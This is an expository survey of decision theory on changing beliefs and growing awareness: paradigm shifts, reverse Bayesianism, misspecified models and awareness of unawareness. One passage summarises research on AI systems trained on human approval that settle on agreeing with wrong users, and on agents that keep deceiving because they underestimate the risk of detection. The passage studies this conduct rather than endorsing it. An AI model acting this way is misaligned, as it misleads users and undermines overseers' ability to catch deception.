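Some of the agent's choices over time can be represented as those of a Bayesian with a single prior. For any agent with paradigm shifts, we can construct this prior by multiplying the agent's forecasts of each next observation. In a seven-toss version of the coin example, the constructed prior gives seven heads a probability of 1/64 × 0.9, or about 0.014, whereas the agent initially assigns it 1/128, or about 0.008. A Bayesian with the constructed prior would make the same choices as the agent on every bet that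 doesn't depend on what happens after a later shift. Someone who saw the agent bet only on the next toss therefore couldn't tell that it had ever replaced its model.

### Beliefs in reserve

Another approach gives the agent a belief for every possible piece of evidence from the start, including evidence it thinks impossible. This is called a conditional probability system. It consists of a probability function P(· | *E*) for every event E that isn't empty, connected by the requirement that

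P(*G* | *E*) = P(*G* | *F*) × P(*F* | *E*)

whenever G is part of F and F is part of E. If P(*F* | *E*) is positive, this is just Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(*G* | *F*) is, and the agent starts afresh with the belief it had in reserve for F.

In *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) prove that a conditional probability system is equivalent to an ordered list of priors. The agent uses the first prior on the list that gives the evidence a positive probability, and conditions it on that evidence. For example, someone who was certain that a coin would land on one of its faces may hear that it didn't, and suppose that it is standing on its edge. They consider something they thought even less possible, such as its having landed on one of two precisely marked spots, only if they learn that it isn't on its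 edge either.

An agent of this kind also follows Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of zero, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose the coin's edge has a thick part and a thin part, and the second prior gives the thin part a probability of 1/8. If the evidence is that the coin is on either the thin part or a marked spot, an agent with an ordered list still uses the second prior, because that prior gives the evidence a positive probability. An agent following Ortoleva's rule multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave the evidence, and adopts the prior with the largest product. If the second prior has a weight of 1/3, and the third has a weight of 1/6 and gave the evidence a probability of 1, the products are 1/24 and 1/6, so the agent adopts the third.

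*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies conditional probability systems to beliefs about causes. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one showing how it depends on the others. Some variables are set at random from outside the model. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models, and in each period it acts by fixing some variables and then observes others. An observation is inexplicable if it is impossible under every model to which the agent gives positive probability. The agent then turns to its reserve beliefs. Halpern and colleagues don't assume that the agent was aware of these beliefs, which are part of the theorist's description of how it will react.

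In one example, a governor in British India wants fewer cobras and considers paying a bounty for dead ones. There can be 0, 1 or 2 snakes. The governor loses 2 points for each snake and 1 more point for paying the bounty.

| | Snakes expected | Score expected | Snakes in fact | Score in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The governor's model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the bounty and that some of these snakes will escape. The governor cannot explain the rise in the number of snakes with that model, so the governor adopts one that includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty. After that, nothing happens to change the governor's beliefs. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent takes the best action given its beliefs and the results leave those beliefs unchanged.

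An agent in a steady state can also keep a mistaken model. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members are certain that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts, and they would have to skip the ritual to find out that it is unnecessary. The commuter who never tried the ferry would have tried it if they had planned for more than one day, but planning ahead doesn't help the tribe, because its members assign zero probability to learning anything from a morning without the ritual.

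### When the truth is not on the list

Halpern and colleagues show that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part in the results and the true model is among those for which the agent has current or reserve beliefs. This is because there are finitely many models and every change of belief eliminates at least one. If chance does affect the results, the agent may keep changing its behaviour forever.

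In their example, the agent chooses left or right in every period and either succeeds or fails. It considers two models.

| | Success on the right | Success on the left |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 75% | 50% |
| Second model | 50% | 75% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the agent favours the first model and goes right. Each success multiplies the odds of the first model by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Successes and failures are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75, so the agent eventually favours the second model and goes left. The results there count against the second model in the same way, so the agent switches sides infinitely often.

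Both models allow for success and failure on either side, so no result is inexplicable. The agent never uses a reserve belief or breaks Bayes' rule, and it keeps the same prior and utility function throughout. It therefore has a representation over time, even though no amount of evidence will settle its behaviour. The endless switching does no harm in this example because both sides are equally good.

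Economists call a set of models misspecified if it doesn't include the true one. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with misspecified models of demand can cycle between actions for ever. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what can happen with two models and two actions. The agent updates by Bayes' rule, then picks a model at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that model were true. Suppose a firm has one model of demand that recommends a high price and another that recommends a low one. If sales at each price support the model that recommends it, the firm eventually settles on one price, but chance determines which, and it may be the worse one. If sales at each price count against the model that recommends it, the firm switches between prices for ever, even though demand never changes. It then charges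 the worse price a fixed share of the time, so its total loss grows without limit. The firm is sure to settle on a particular model only when that model fits better at both prices.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that cycles can occur even if the true model is on the agent's list. Several models may predict the same results for the agent's current action but differ on which action is best next.

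*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI systems trained on human approval. The agent in the paper can either agree with a user who is wrong or give an honest correction. It believes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. In reality, neither probability determines the other.

Suppose agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent. An agent that usually agrees will learn that θ is about 0.6, conclude that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and go on agreeing. An agent that is usually honest will go on being honest. If agreement instead wins approval 30 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent, each behaviour makes the other look better, and the agent alternates between them. For honesty to be the only behaviour that can last, it must win approval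 more than half the time and agreement must win it less than half the time. If the agent could estimate the two chances separately, honesty would only need to win approval more often than agreement does.

Xu and colleagues also consider an agent whose models rule out a high risk of being caught in a deception. Suppose deceiving maximises expected utility as long as the risk is below 40 per cent, and the agent's models allow for risks of up to 30 per cent. Even if it is caught 70 per cent of the time, the agent will settle on an estimate of 30 per cent and keep deceiving, and raising the true risk won't change its behaviour.

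Language models from six families reportedly behave as the theory predicts. The mathematics shows what follows if an agent has these blind spots, but the models' matching behaviour is weaker evidence that they have them, because other false beliefs could produce the same pattern.

### A prior over every model

One reply is that the agent should have started with a better prior. If it gives every model some probability from the beginning, the evidence will shift probability towards the models that predict well, and the agent will not need to break Bayes' rule. In the framework of Halpern and colleagues, an agent that gives every causal model a positive probability never meets inexplicable evidence and needs no reserve beliefs.

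This reply is convincing for the coin. The agent has already given the biased coin a weight of 0.05, and averaging two models takes almost no effort. If one coin in twenty is biased, a dollar ticket on heads after six heads is worth 76 cents on average, so an agent that pays 90 cents for it loses 14 cents on average.

Ortoleva suggests several reasons why an agent might still use only one model, as some psychologists think people do. Working out what a model predicts takes effort, so an investor may not want to estimate every economic model they can think of. An agent may also prefer simple theories, or ignore improbable ones, just as people often ignore improbable outcomes. Ortoleva also cites work by Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson, who found that considering complex theories can lead people to fit their data too closely and predict worse.

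Weinstein argues that nobody could list every possible model anyway. Someone certain that a coin is fair will still give heads a probability of 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. To avoid this, they could spread their prior over every possible bias. But if the coin then alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses, they will grow more confident that it is fair and that the next toss is unpredictable, even though anyone watching could easily predict it. They could add alternation to the prior, but there would always be other patterns they had left out. Weinstein compares this to requiring a chess player to choose a complete strategy before the first move.

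In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could generate. It gives some weight to every computable theory, and more to simpler ones. No computer can calculate this prior, so an agent would have to approximate it.

A simpler way to enlarge the prior is to add a single possibility, that the evidence doesn't arise as described. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which an acquaintance from work asks for money. The request is so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam. Ortoleva's agent might also change its view after something so unlikely, but it would do so by replacing its prior. Noor and Yang's agent has allowed for deception all along and only applies Bayes' rule. This works for doubts that the agent can describe in advance, because to update, it needs to know how likely such an email would be if it were being deceived.

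An agent that switches models only when a rival does clearly better may keep a wrong model even when the correct one is available. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba finds that this can happen even with an infinite amount of data. The outcome depends partly on how concentrated the agent's prior is within each model. A simple wrong model with a concentrated prior can be more persistent than a complex correct one.

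A theorist can still attribute a richer prior to the agent after the fact, and Weinstein's construction provides one. But that prior includes every model the agent would adopt after any sequence of observations, so the agent would have to foresee all its own changes of model before it could use the prior to make decisions.

Halpern and colleagues can give the governor a reserve belief about cobra breeding because they included breeding among the variables from the start. They note that we could also interpret the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes. In that case, the governor could not have given breeding a probability, however open-minded their prior was about the causes they did know.

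## Adding possibilities the agent had never considered

The commuter's original prior gave a closed bridge no probability, not even zero, so conditioning can't produce one. Someone who gives a closure zero probability is certain that the bridge will stay open and would bet everything on it, whereas a commuter who has never thought of closures has no opinion either way. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) describes a test for this difference, in which an agent is unaware of an event if it acts as though neither the event nor its opposite could matter. No probability function can produce that behaviour, because an event and its opposite can't both have a probability of zero.

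### Expansion and refinement

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways of becoming aware of something, refinement and expansion. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to a cinema that may be showing a French or a German film, either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Your awareness grows by refinement if you then realise that the language in the film could be easy or difficult, which splits each possibility in two. It grows by expansion if you realise instead that the film could be a drama, which leaves the original four possibilities as they are and adds a French drama and a German drama.

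For the commuter, dividing jams into accidents and roadworks is a refinement, while adding the closure is an expansion. After a refinement, the old states still cover every possibility, so the commuter could keep a probability of 0.3 for a jam and divide it between the two kinds. In an expansion, the commuter has to take some probability from the old states and give it to the new one.

### Karni and Vierø's theory

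The best-known account of how beliefs should change in these cases is Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (working paper 2010, final version 2013). They define a state as a list of the outcome that each act would yield. The commuter knows of two acts and three outcomes (trips of 20, 35 and 60 minutes), so there are 3² = 9 conceivable states. The commuter is sure that the tunnel takes 35 minutes and the bridge either 20 or 60, so they think only two of these states are possible and give the other seven a probability of zero.

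Three kinds of discovery can change this picture:

- A new outcome, such as a 120-minute trip, raises the number of conceivable states to 16. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could have considered drowning or turning back, but not finding a new continent.
- A new act, such as taking a ferry, refines the states, since each one must now also list how long the ferry would take.
- A new link connects a known act to a known outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. Here the agent could already conceive of the state but gave it zero probability.

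Karni and Vierø assume that the agent can rank all acts, where an act assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each conceivable state. When the set of conceivable states changes, the set of acts changes too, so some axiom has to connect the agent's old preferences to the new ones. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and add two requirements.

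The first requirement is that attitudes to known risks stay fixed. If the commuter prefers a certain 35-minute trip to an even chance of 20 or 60 minutes, learning about closures doesn't change that. The second is that if two acts yield the same outcomes as each other in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it ranked their counterparts on the old states. If the commuter prefers one bet on the traffic to another, and both are cancelled when the bridge is closed, the commuter should still prefer the first. A parallel requirement covers new acts. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) cites a proof that the first requirement follows from the others, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately.

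Karni and Vierø prove that an agent meets these conditions if and only if its new utility function agrees with the old one about the old outcomes, up to the choice of zero and unit, and any two old states that had positive probability keep their relative probabilities:

P⁺(*s*) / P⁺(*t*) = P(*s*) / P(*t*),

where P is the old probability function and P⁺ the new one. When a new act has split the states, the rule applies to the event that each old state has become.

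The proof resembles the argument from dynamic consistency to Bayes' rule. If two acts agree in the new states, those states cancel out of the comparison, which leaves a sum of utility differences over the old states, weighted by P⁺. For every such pair of acts, this sum must have the same sign as the sum weighted by P, so P⁺ must be a constant multiple of P on the old states.

Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism. If the commuter later learned that closures were impossible, conditioning would take them from P⁺ back to P.

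### The closed bridge

Reaching the closed bridge and turning round takes 30 minutes and the detour takes another 90, so the whole trip takes 120 minutes. Suppose the commuter now assigns a probability of 0.1 to a closure on any future morning and splits the remaining 0.9 between the other two states in the old ratio of 7 to 3.

| | Clear | Jammed | Closed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | |
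| New probability | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.1 | |
| Take the bridge | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 40.8 minutes |
| Take the tunnel | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

With a 0.1 probability of closure, the bridge's average rises from 32 minutes to 40.8, so the commuter switches to the tunnel, which averages 35. But the rule doesn't determine that probability. If the probability of a closure is *c*, the bridge averages 32 + 88*c* minutes, which is more than 35 once *c* passes about 0.034. A commuter who gave closures a probability of 0.02 would also be following the rule, but would stay with the bridge.

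So reverse Bayesianism alone doesn't predict which route the commuter will take. More generally, *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2018) proves that when an agent discovers new outcomes, the theory allows any reversal of preference among the acts the agent can actually perform, even if an observer knows how the agent ranks the outcomes. The theory does restrict choices among imaginary acts, such as bets that are called off if the bridge is closed, but an observer may never see the agent make such a choice.

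Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesians are in the same position, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior either. The comparison is fair for a single discovery. But a Bayesian needs to choose a prior only once, and it then fixes the response to all later evidence, whereas a reverse Bayesian has to choose a new probability after every discovery. As an agent makes more discoveries, its original beliefs therefore become less useful for predicting its choices.

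Chakravarty and colleagues constrain the new probabilities further by assuming that the results of different acts are independent. Suppose the commuter has never heard of the ferry, then learns that it exists and is as likely to take 51 minutes as 15. Reverse Bayesianism requires only that the probabilities of the two states with a jam add up to 0.3. Independence requires each to be 0.15. Independence doesn't determine how likely the ferry is to be slow, so the commuter still has to learn that separately. The assumption also isn't always reasonable, because if drivers who see a jam switch to the ferry, it will tend to be slow on mornings with a jam.

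Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule without assuming expected utility. Their agents have definite probabilities but may combine them with outcomes in some other way. Someone who kept the ratio of 7 to 3 after discovering closures might therefore not be an expected utility maximiser.

### Revising utilities as well as probabilities

Karni and Vierø's agent can discover new outcomes, but it never splits an old outcome into finer ones. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) allows both states and outcomes to be incomplete or too coarse. In its example, someone planning a nuclear power plant on an island may not have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without considering which direction it could come from.

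Dietrich also doesn't assume lotteries with given probabilities, and derives probabilities entirely from preferences, as in Savage's theorem. He compares an agent's preferences across contexts, each with its own set of states and outcomes, and adapts Savage's six axioms.

1. In every context, the agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
2. If two acts agree in some states, their ranking depends neither on the outcomes they share there nor on how finely the agent divides those states.
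3. The agent ranks outcomes the same way given any event that matters to its choices.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, even if it learns of new ones.
5. In every context, the agent prefers at least one act to another.
6. The agent can always divide the states further, for instance by adding the results of coin tosses, until changing an act on any one piece doesn't reverse a strict preference. Adding such events leaves its existing preferences alone, and it ranks bets on them the same way in every context.

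An agent meets all six axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in every context and three conditions hold when the context changes. First, the utilities of outcomes it conceives in the same way as before may change only in their zero and unit. Second, the probabilities of events it conceives in the same way all change by the same factor, as in reverse Bayesianism. Third, enough events, such as runs of coin tosses, have probabilities that never change. If the context never changes, the first two conditions have no effect and the theorem becomes Savage's.

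Dietrich's rule is more permissive than Karni and Vierø's when an agent refines a state. A commuter who splits jams into accidents and roadworks no longer conceives of a jam as a single state, so Dietrich's rule doesn't require their probabilities to add up to 0.3. Dietrich gives the example of someone who thinks war between two countries likely until asking which country would attack, and then finds each attack improbable. A refinement can change the commuter's choice between the bridge and the tunnel under Dietrich's rule, but not under Karni and Vierø's.

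The first rule means that an agent can follow all three rules without having one utility function that works in every context. Suppose an agent considers outcomes A, B, E and F on Monday, A, B, C and D on Tuesday, and C, D, E and F on Wednesday. On Monday, going from A to B is worth as much as going from E to F. On Tuesday, going from A to B is worth as much as going from C to D. On Wednesday, going from E to F is worth twice as much as going from C to D. Any two days have only two outcomes in common, so we can always put their utilities on the same scale, but no scale fits all three days. This agent has a representation at a time but not over time, for reasons unrelated to its probabilities. This can happen only if the agent stops considering some outcomes, either because it forgets them or because it splits them into finer ones.

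### When the new possibility is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of a new possibility may give the agent evidence about the old ones.

Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. After Einstein proposed it, they came to accept it, and they also became more confident that everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast each person was moving.

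In the second example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner had claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, and an affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

Suppose you gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and a friendship 0.2, and you now give the party 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism for states would make an affair 0.4 and a friendship without a party 0.1, which keeps the old ratio of 4 to 1. But friends also plan parties, so friendship as a whole now has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than an affair. The example therefore breaks the rule if we apply the rule to "friendship", but not if we apply it to "friendship without a party". Steele and Stefánsson apply it to simple propositions such as "friendship", and accept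 that it may be defensible in the narrower setting that Karni and Vierø consider.

Their third example is harder to deal with. When it occurs to you that the film's language could be easy or difficult, you remember that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely. If you now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. No new state can account for this change, because you have only refined the old possibilities, which still cover everything.

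The commuter might reason in a similar way. If the bridge closed because its surface is breaking up, there may be more jams on the days when it is open. Suppose the commuter gives closures a probability of only 0.02 but now thinks the bridge is equally likely to be jammed or clear on other mornings. The bridge route then averages 41.6 minutes, compared with 33.8 if the ratio of clear to jammed mornings had stayed at 7 to 3. The commuter switches to the tunnel almost entirely because the closure suggests more jams.

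Steele and Stefánsson consider three replies. One is that the old propositions have changed their meaning, so "the speed of light is the same for everyone" was a different claim before relativity. They answer that this reply makes the rule much less interesting, because the physicists themselves regarded the claim as the same.

Another reply is that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller from the start, so you have only corrected some careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson agree that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but point out that you couldn't have made it without the idea of difficult language.

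The last reply divides the change into two steps. First you become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the learning in the second step would have no obvious cause. This objection is strong in the cinema example, where nothing happens except that you have a thought, but weaker in the physicists' case, because they had experimental evidence to consider once they had the theory.

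A weaker rule would keep the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. It works for the surprise party, because your suspicion can stay at 0.8 on the assumption that there is no party. But after a refinement the old possibilities still cover everything, so the rule forbids the change at the cinema. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject it for refinements, but leave open whether it holds for expansions.

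Finding that you had overlooked something can also be evidence in itself. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes someone who is confident that they fully understand a situation and sees another person do something odd. The observer would naturally conclude that the other person is irrational. If the observer then discovers a consideration they had missed, they may decide that the other person had a good reason.

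It may also matter who points out the new possibility. A tunnel operator that puts up posters about bridge closures has an interest in how the commuter reacts. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this worry about using reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings, where one party may make another aware of a possibility for its own ends. The paper applies the rule only to the kinds of opponent that the newly aware party can't rule out.

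Another objection, from Schipper, is that an agent may doubt a prior that has just turned out to leave something out. Even a little doubt can matter if the agent acts on its single most probable prior, as in Ortoleva's model. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a prior on which the probability of a jam is one half, and 0.1 to one on which it is two thirds. The agent then discovers a distinction that splits both states. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to extend either prior. If the agent sees ten equally good ways to extend the first and only one way to extend the second, each version of the first gets a weight of 0.09, while the second keeps its 0.1. The agent therefore switches to the second prior, and its probability for a jam rises from one half to two thirds, even though it has applied reverse Bayesianism to each prior and to the weights.

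An agent that averaged its priors would assign a jam a probability of about 0.52 both before and after the discovery. Schipper's result is therefore a reason to doubt reverse Bayesianism only for agents that commit to one prior at a time.

### Evidence that the agent could not have foreseen

People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same moment. The commuter, for example, discovered that bridges can close by driving up to a closed one. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule that handles the discovery and the learning together.

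In Piermont's example, a patient knows that one of three diseases explains his symptoms. He gives A probability 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then rings to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on this, because he had no probability for C2. Under Piermont's rule, he should first extend his old probabilities to the new distinction and then condition. If he divides C's probability equally, C1 and C2 each have 1/8. Ruling out C2 leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

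The patient may do both steps at once, without stating the intermediate probabilities, but the rule still restricts the result. A and B must keep their ratio of 2 to 1, because the news doesn't contradict any part of either. C can't become more likely, and how far its probability falls depends on how the patient divides it, so the probability of A must end up between 1/2 and 2/3. If the news didn't rule anything out, the patient would have to keep his old probabilities for A, B and C, as reverse Bayesianism requires for a refinement. The rule would reduce to Bayes' rule if the news didn't introduce any new distinction.

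The restrictions nearly vanish when the evidence could be true or false under each of the old possibilities. Suppose the commuter has never thought about football matches and hears on the radio that there is one today. Jams and clear mornings can both happen with or without a match, and the old prior doesn't specify how likely each combination is. The commuter may then give a jam any probability above 0 and below 1. Bayes' rule requires only that anything the commuter thought impossible remain impossible. Piermont calls this kind of learning a paradigm shift, and argues that the rule should place no further limits on the new beliefs, because nothing in the old beliefs bears on the new evidence.

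This affects the two-step reply to Steele and Stefánsson. At the cinema, the probability of a thriller rose from 0.5 to 0.6. To save the rule, one could suppose that a third of the probability of a comedy came from cases you have since ruled out, such as those where the owner has sophisticated tastes. Removing them leaves 0.5 for thrillers and 0.33 for comedies, a ratio of 3 to 2. The same method works for any change that doesn't give positive probability to an old possibility that had none. If we may always add a second step, no counterexample of this kind refutes reverse Bayesianism, but the rule no longer excludes much.

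### Conditioning in a larger state space

An outsider who already knows every possibility the agent will discover may be able to describe all the agent's changes of belief as ordinary conditioning. Piermont proves that this works for any series of refinements, as long as each change follows his rule and the agent never has to accept something its earlier beliefs ruled out. A single prior on the finest set of states then reproduces the agent's beliefs at every stage.

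Suppose the doctor rings the patient again to say that A also has two variants and that the tests rule out A2. If the patient divides his probability for A equally between A1 and A2, his beliefs change as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the doctor rules out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| After the doctor rules out A2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

To an outsider, the patient looks like someone who gave A1, A2 and B a probability of 1/4 each, and C1 and C2 1/8 each, and then conditioned twice. If his utilities stay the same, this prior accounts for all his choices among the options he was aware of at the time. His choices over time can therefore be represented as maximising expected utility with a single prior, but only on a state space he didn't have when he made the first choice.

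Expansion is less straightforward, because the agent's original probabilities already add up to 1 without the new state. Piermont notes that one can turn an expansion into a refinement by including an event for whatever the agent doesn't yet understand, then splitting off part of it with each discovery. Some agents do assign probability to the unknown. For example, those in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) form beliefs about sampling things they have never seen. But the commuter didn't, so an outsider who includes such an event is adding something to the commuter's beliefs.

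The commuter's earlier choices limit the initial probability the outsider can assign to closures. If it were 0.1, the commuter would never have taken the bridge, but anything below 0.034 is consistent with their choices. With a probability of 0.01, the bridge takes 32.9 minutes on average, so the commuter would take it, as they did. The outsider can treat the discovery as evidence that is 11 times as likely if the bridge is going to be closed as if it isn't, and equally likely whether an open bridge is clear or jammed. Conditioning on this evidence gives exactly the probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.1 that reverse Bayesianism allowed.

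This description fits every trip the commuter has made, but it also has implications for trips and bets they never considered. Someone who gave a closure a probability of 0.01 would pay up to a dollar for a ticket worth $100 if the bridge closed. They would also check a free list of closures before leaving, since avoiding a 120-minute trip one morning in a hundred saves 0.85 minutes on average. The unaware commuter would do neither. Testing this by offering them the ticket would require mentioning closures, which would make the commuter aware of them.

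## Choosing while expecting the model to be incomplete

Someone who has driven up to a closed bridge may suspect that more surprises are coming. They can't list them, because anything on the list would no longer be a surprise of this kind. But the suspicion may still change what they do, such as how early they leave for an important meeting. To model this person as maximising expected utility, we need to assign a probability and a utility to something they can't describe.

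### An outcome called "none of the above"

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a single outcome, *x*, to the agent's list of possible outcomes. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown outcome, many or none. A state still assigns an outcome to each act, but that outcome can now be *x*. In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has thought of. That makes 3² = 9 states, of which four can be fully described and five involve *x*.

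The agent maximises expected utility as usual, with one extra utility, u(*x*), for its attitude to the unknown. Suppose the commuter, who so far knows only about clear and jammed mornings, assigns a probability of 0.02 to something new happening on the bridge and dreads it as much as a 220-minute trip. The bridge then averages 0.98 × 32 + 0.02 × 220 = 35.8 minutes, so the commuter takes the tunnel. Someone who found the unknown exciting would give it a higher utility and might take the bridge for that reason.

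The choice of route doesn't reveal both the probability and the utility of something new, since a 0.05 chance of something as bad as a 107-minute trip would produce the same average. If the commuter is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if something new happens and one that pays $100 with a known 2 per cent chance, their probability for something new is 0.02. To find the utility, we need choices that make a difference only if something new happens. The commuter knows of no trip as bad as 220 minutes, so they have to compare mixtures. Suppose they are indifferent between a certain 60 minutes and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the new thing and 20 minutes otherwise. If the new thing is as bad as *L* minutes, then 0.2 × *L* + 0.8 × 20 = 60, which gives *L* = 220.

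In this theory, an act may yield *x* only in states where the agent discovers something new, because nobody could keep a promise to deliver an undiscovered outcome if nothing new were discovered. Karni and Vierø argue that this is why one can't simply add a catch-all to the standard theory, which would require the agent to rank an act that yields *x* in every state. A fixed set of states would also leave no way to represent how likely a discovery is, or how that probability changes after one.

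Offering the ticket might put the idea of something new into the commuter's head. A test using the two medicines avoids this problem. Suppose the patient thinks the old medicine succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, while the new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and does something unknown the other 10 per cent. The patient is offered a bet on either medicine. The bet delivers the same benefit as a success if the medicine works, and the same result as a failure if it doesn't. The patient bets on the new medicine but chooses to take the old one.

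If success and failure were the only outcomes the patient had in mind, taking a medicine would be equivalent to holding the bet on it. The reversal therefore indicates that the patient is allowing for something else, although nobody has mentioned unknown effects. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the patient takes the old medicine when 0.7 + 0.1 × u(*x*) is below 0.6, so u(*x*) is below −1. The test works only if the bets pay out in health. If they paid money, the patient might bet on the new medicine but take the old one because the new one has a known side effect.

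### After a discovery

After the commuter discovers closures, "none of the above" covers one thing fewer. Karni and Vierø require the states that the commuter could already describe to keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism. The states that involved *x* must also keep their relative probabilities, with each now treated as the set of finer states that the discovery split it into. But the probability of one group relative to the other can shift in either direction. These requirements allow all three revisions below.

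| | Clear | Jammed | Closed | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.686 | 0.294 | – | 0.02 |
| Sense of ignorance shrinks | 0.686 | 0.294 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sense of ignorance stays the same | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sense of ignorance grows | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Karni and Vierø suggest that explorers' sense of ignorance shrank as they mapped more of the Earth, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up so many questions that it made people feel more ignorant. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, but an observer can tell afterwards by checking whether the agent has become more or less willing to bet on something new. If the sense of ignorance stays the same, the probability of a closure has to be taken entirely from the probabilities of clear and jammed mornings.

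The same method can represent oversights. An agent that has simplified a decision into one of Savage's small worlds may suspect that it has left out an outcome it knows about. The catch-all then stands for whatever the agent forgot to include.

### Discoveries over many periods

An agent that looks several periods ahead has to allow for discoveries that lead to further discoveries. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) represents this with a tree in which each discovery adds branches to everything that follows. With two acts and one known outcome, the tree has 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three, whereas a tree with four fixed possibilities each period would have 4, 16 and 64.

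The agent can't draw up a complete plan for such a tree and be sure that it will still be best later, because it doesn't know how much it will like the things it discovers. Vierø gets round this by having the agent treat everything it can't yet describe in the same way, no matter when or where it might turn up. The value of a plan is then

V = Σₜ βᵗ Σₕ P(*h*) u(outcome of the plan in history *h* at time *t*),

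where β discounts the future and any outcome that the agent can't describe today gets the same utility, u*. When the agent discovers a new outcome, it replaces u* with that outcome's own utility and keeps the utilities it had already assigned.

This makes the agent dynamically consistent only looking forward. The agent expects to follow its plan as far as it can now describe it. It may change course after a discovery, but will still think the plan was right given what it knew at the time. Its choices therefore have a representation at each time, with rules that connect one time to the next, but in general they have no representation over time with a prior and utility function that the agent held from the start.

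Vierø applies the model to an investor who owns a single asset and knows of only one dividend that it might pay. The asset could be a factory that makes plastic for water bottles, and the investor might later learn that the plastic has a new use or that it is toxic. Prices and expectations of future prices both jump when the investor learns of a new dividend. Even if the asset pays the familiar dividend in the next period, its price will usually differ from what the investor originally expected, because the investor now knows that the new dividend could be paid again. Asset prices are therefore more volatile than in a model without discoveries, even though the investor knew all along that discoveries were possible.

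One of the axioms requires that u* never change. Vierø calls it "perhaps, the most controversial", since it means that a nasty surprise can't make the agent expect the next one to be any better or worse. She defends it by arguing that the agent knows nothing about how good or bad unknown outcomes tend to be, so it can reasonably keep the same attitude towards them. This argument is convincing for a first surprise but becomes less so as surprises accumulate. A commuter whose surprises on the bridge have all been long delays has learned something about what surprises there are like, even if the next one will have a different cause.

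### The probability of something new

Past surprises can at least help the commuter estimate how often new ones will occur. Burkhard Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* considers an agent that draws one object after another and can't describe any of them beforehand. The agent can still think about patterns, such as the third object being the same as the first, or the fourth being unlike any before it. It can also bet on these patterns, because anyone can check afterwards whether they occurred.

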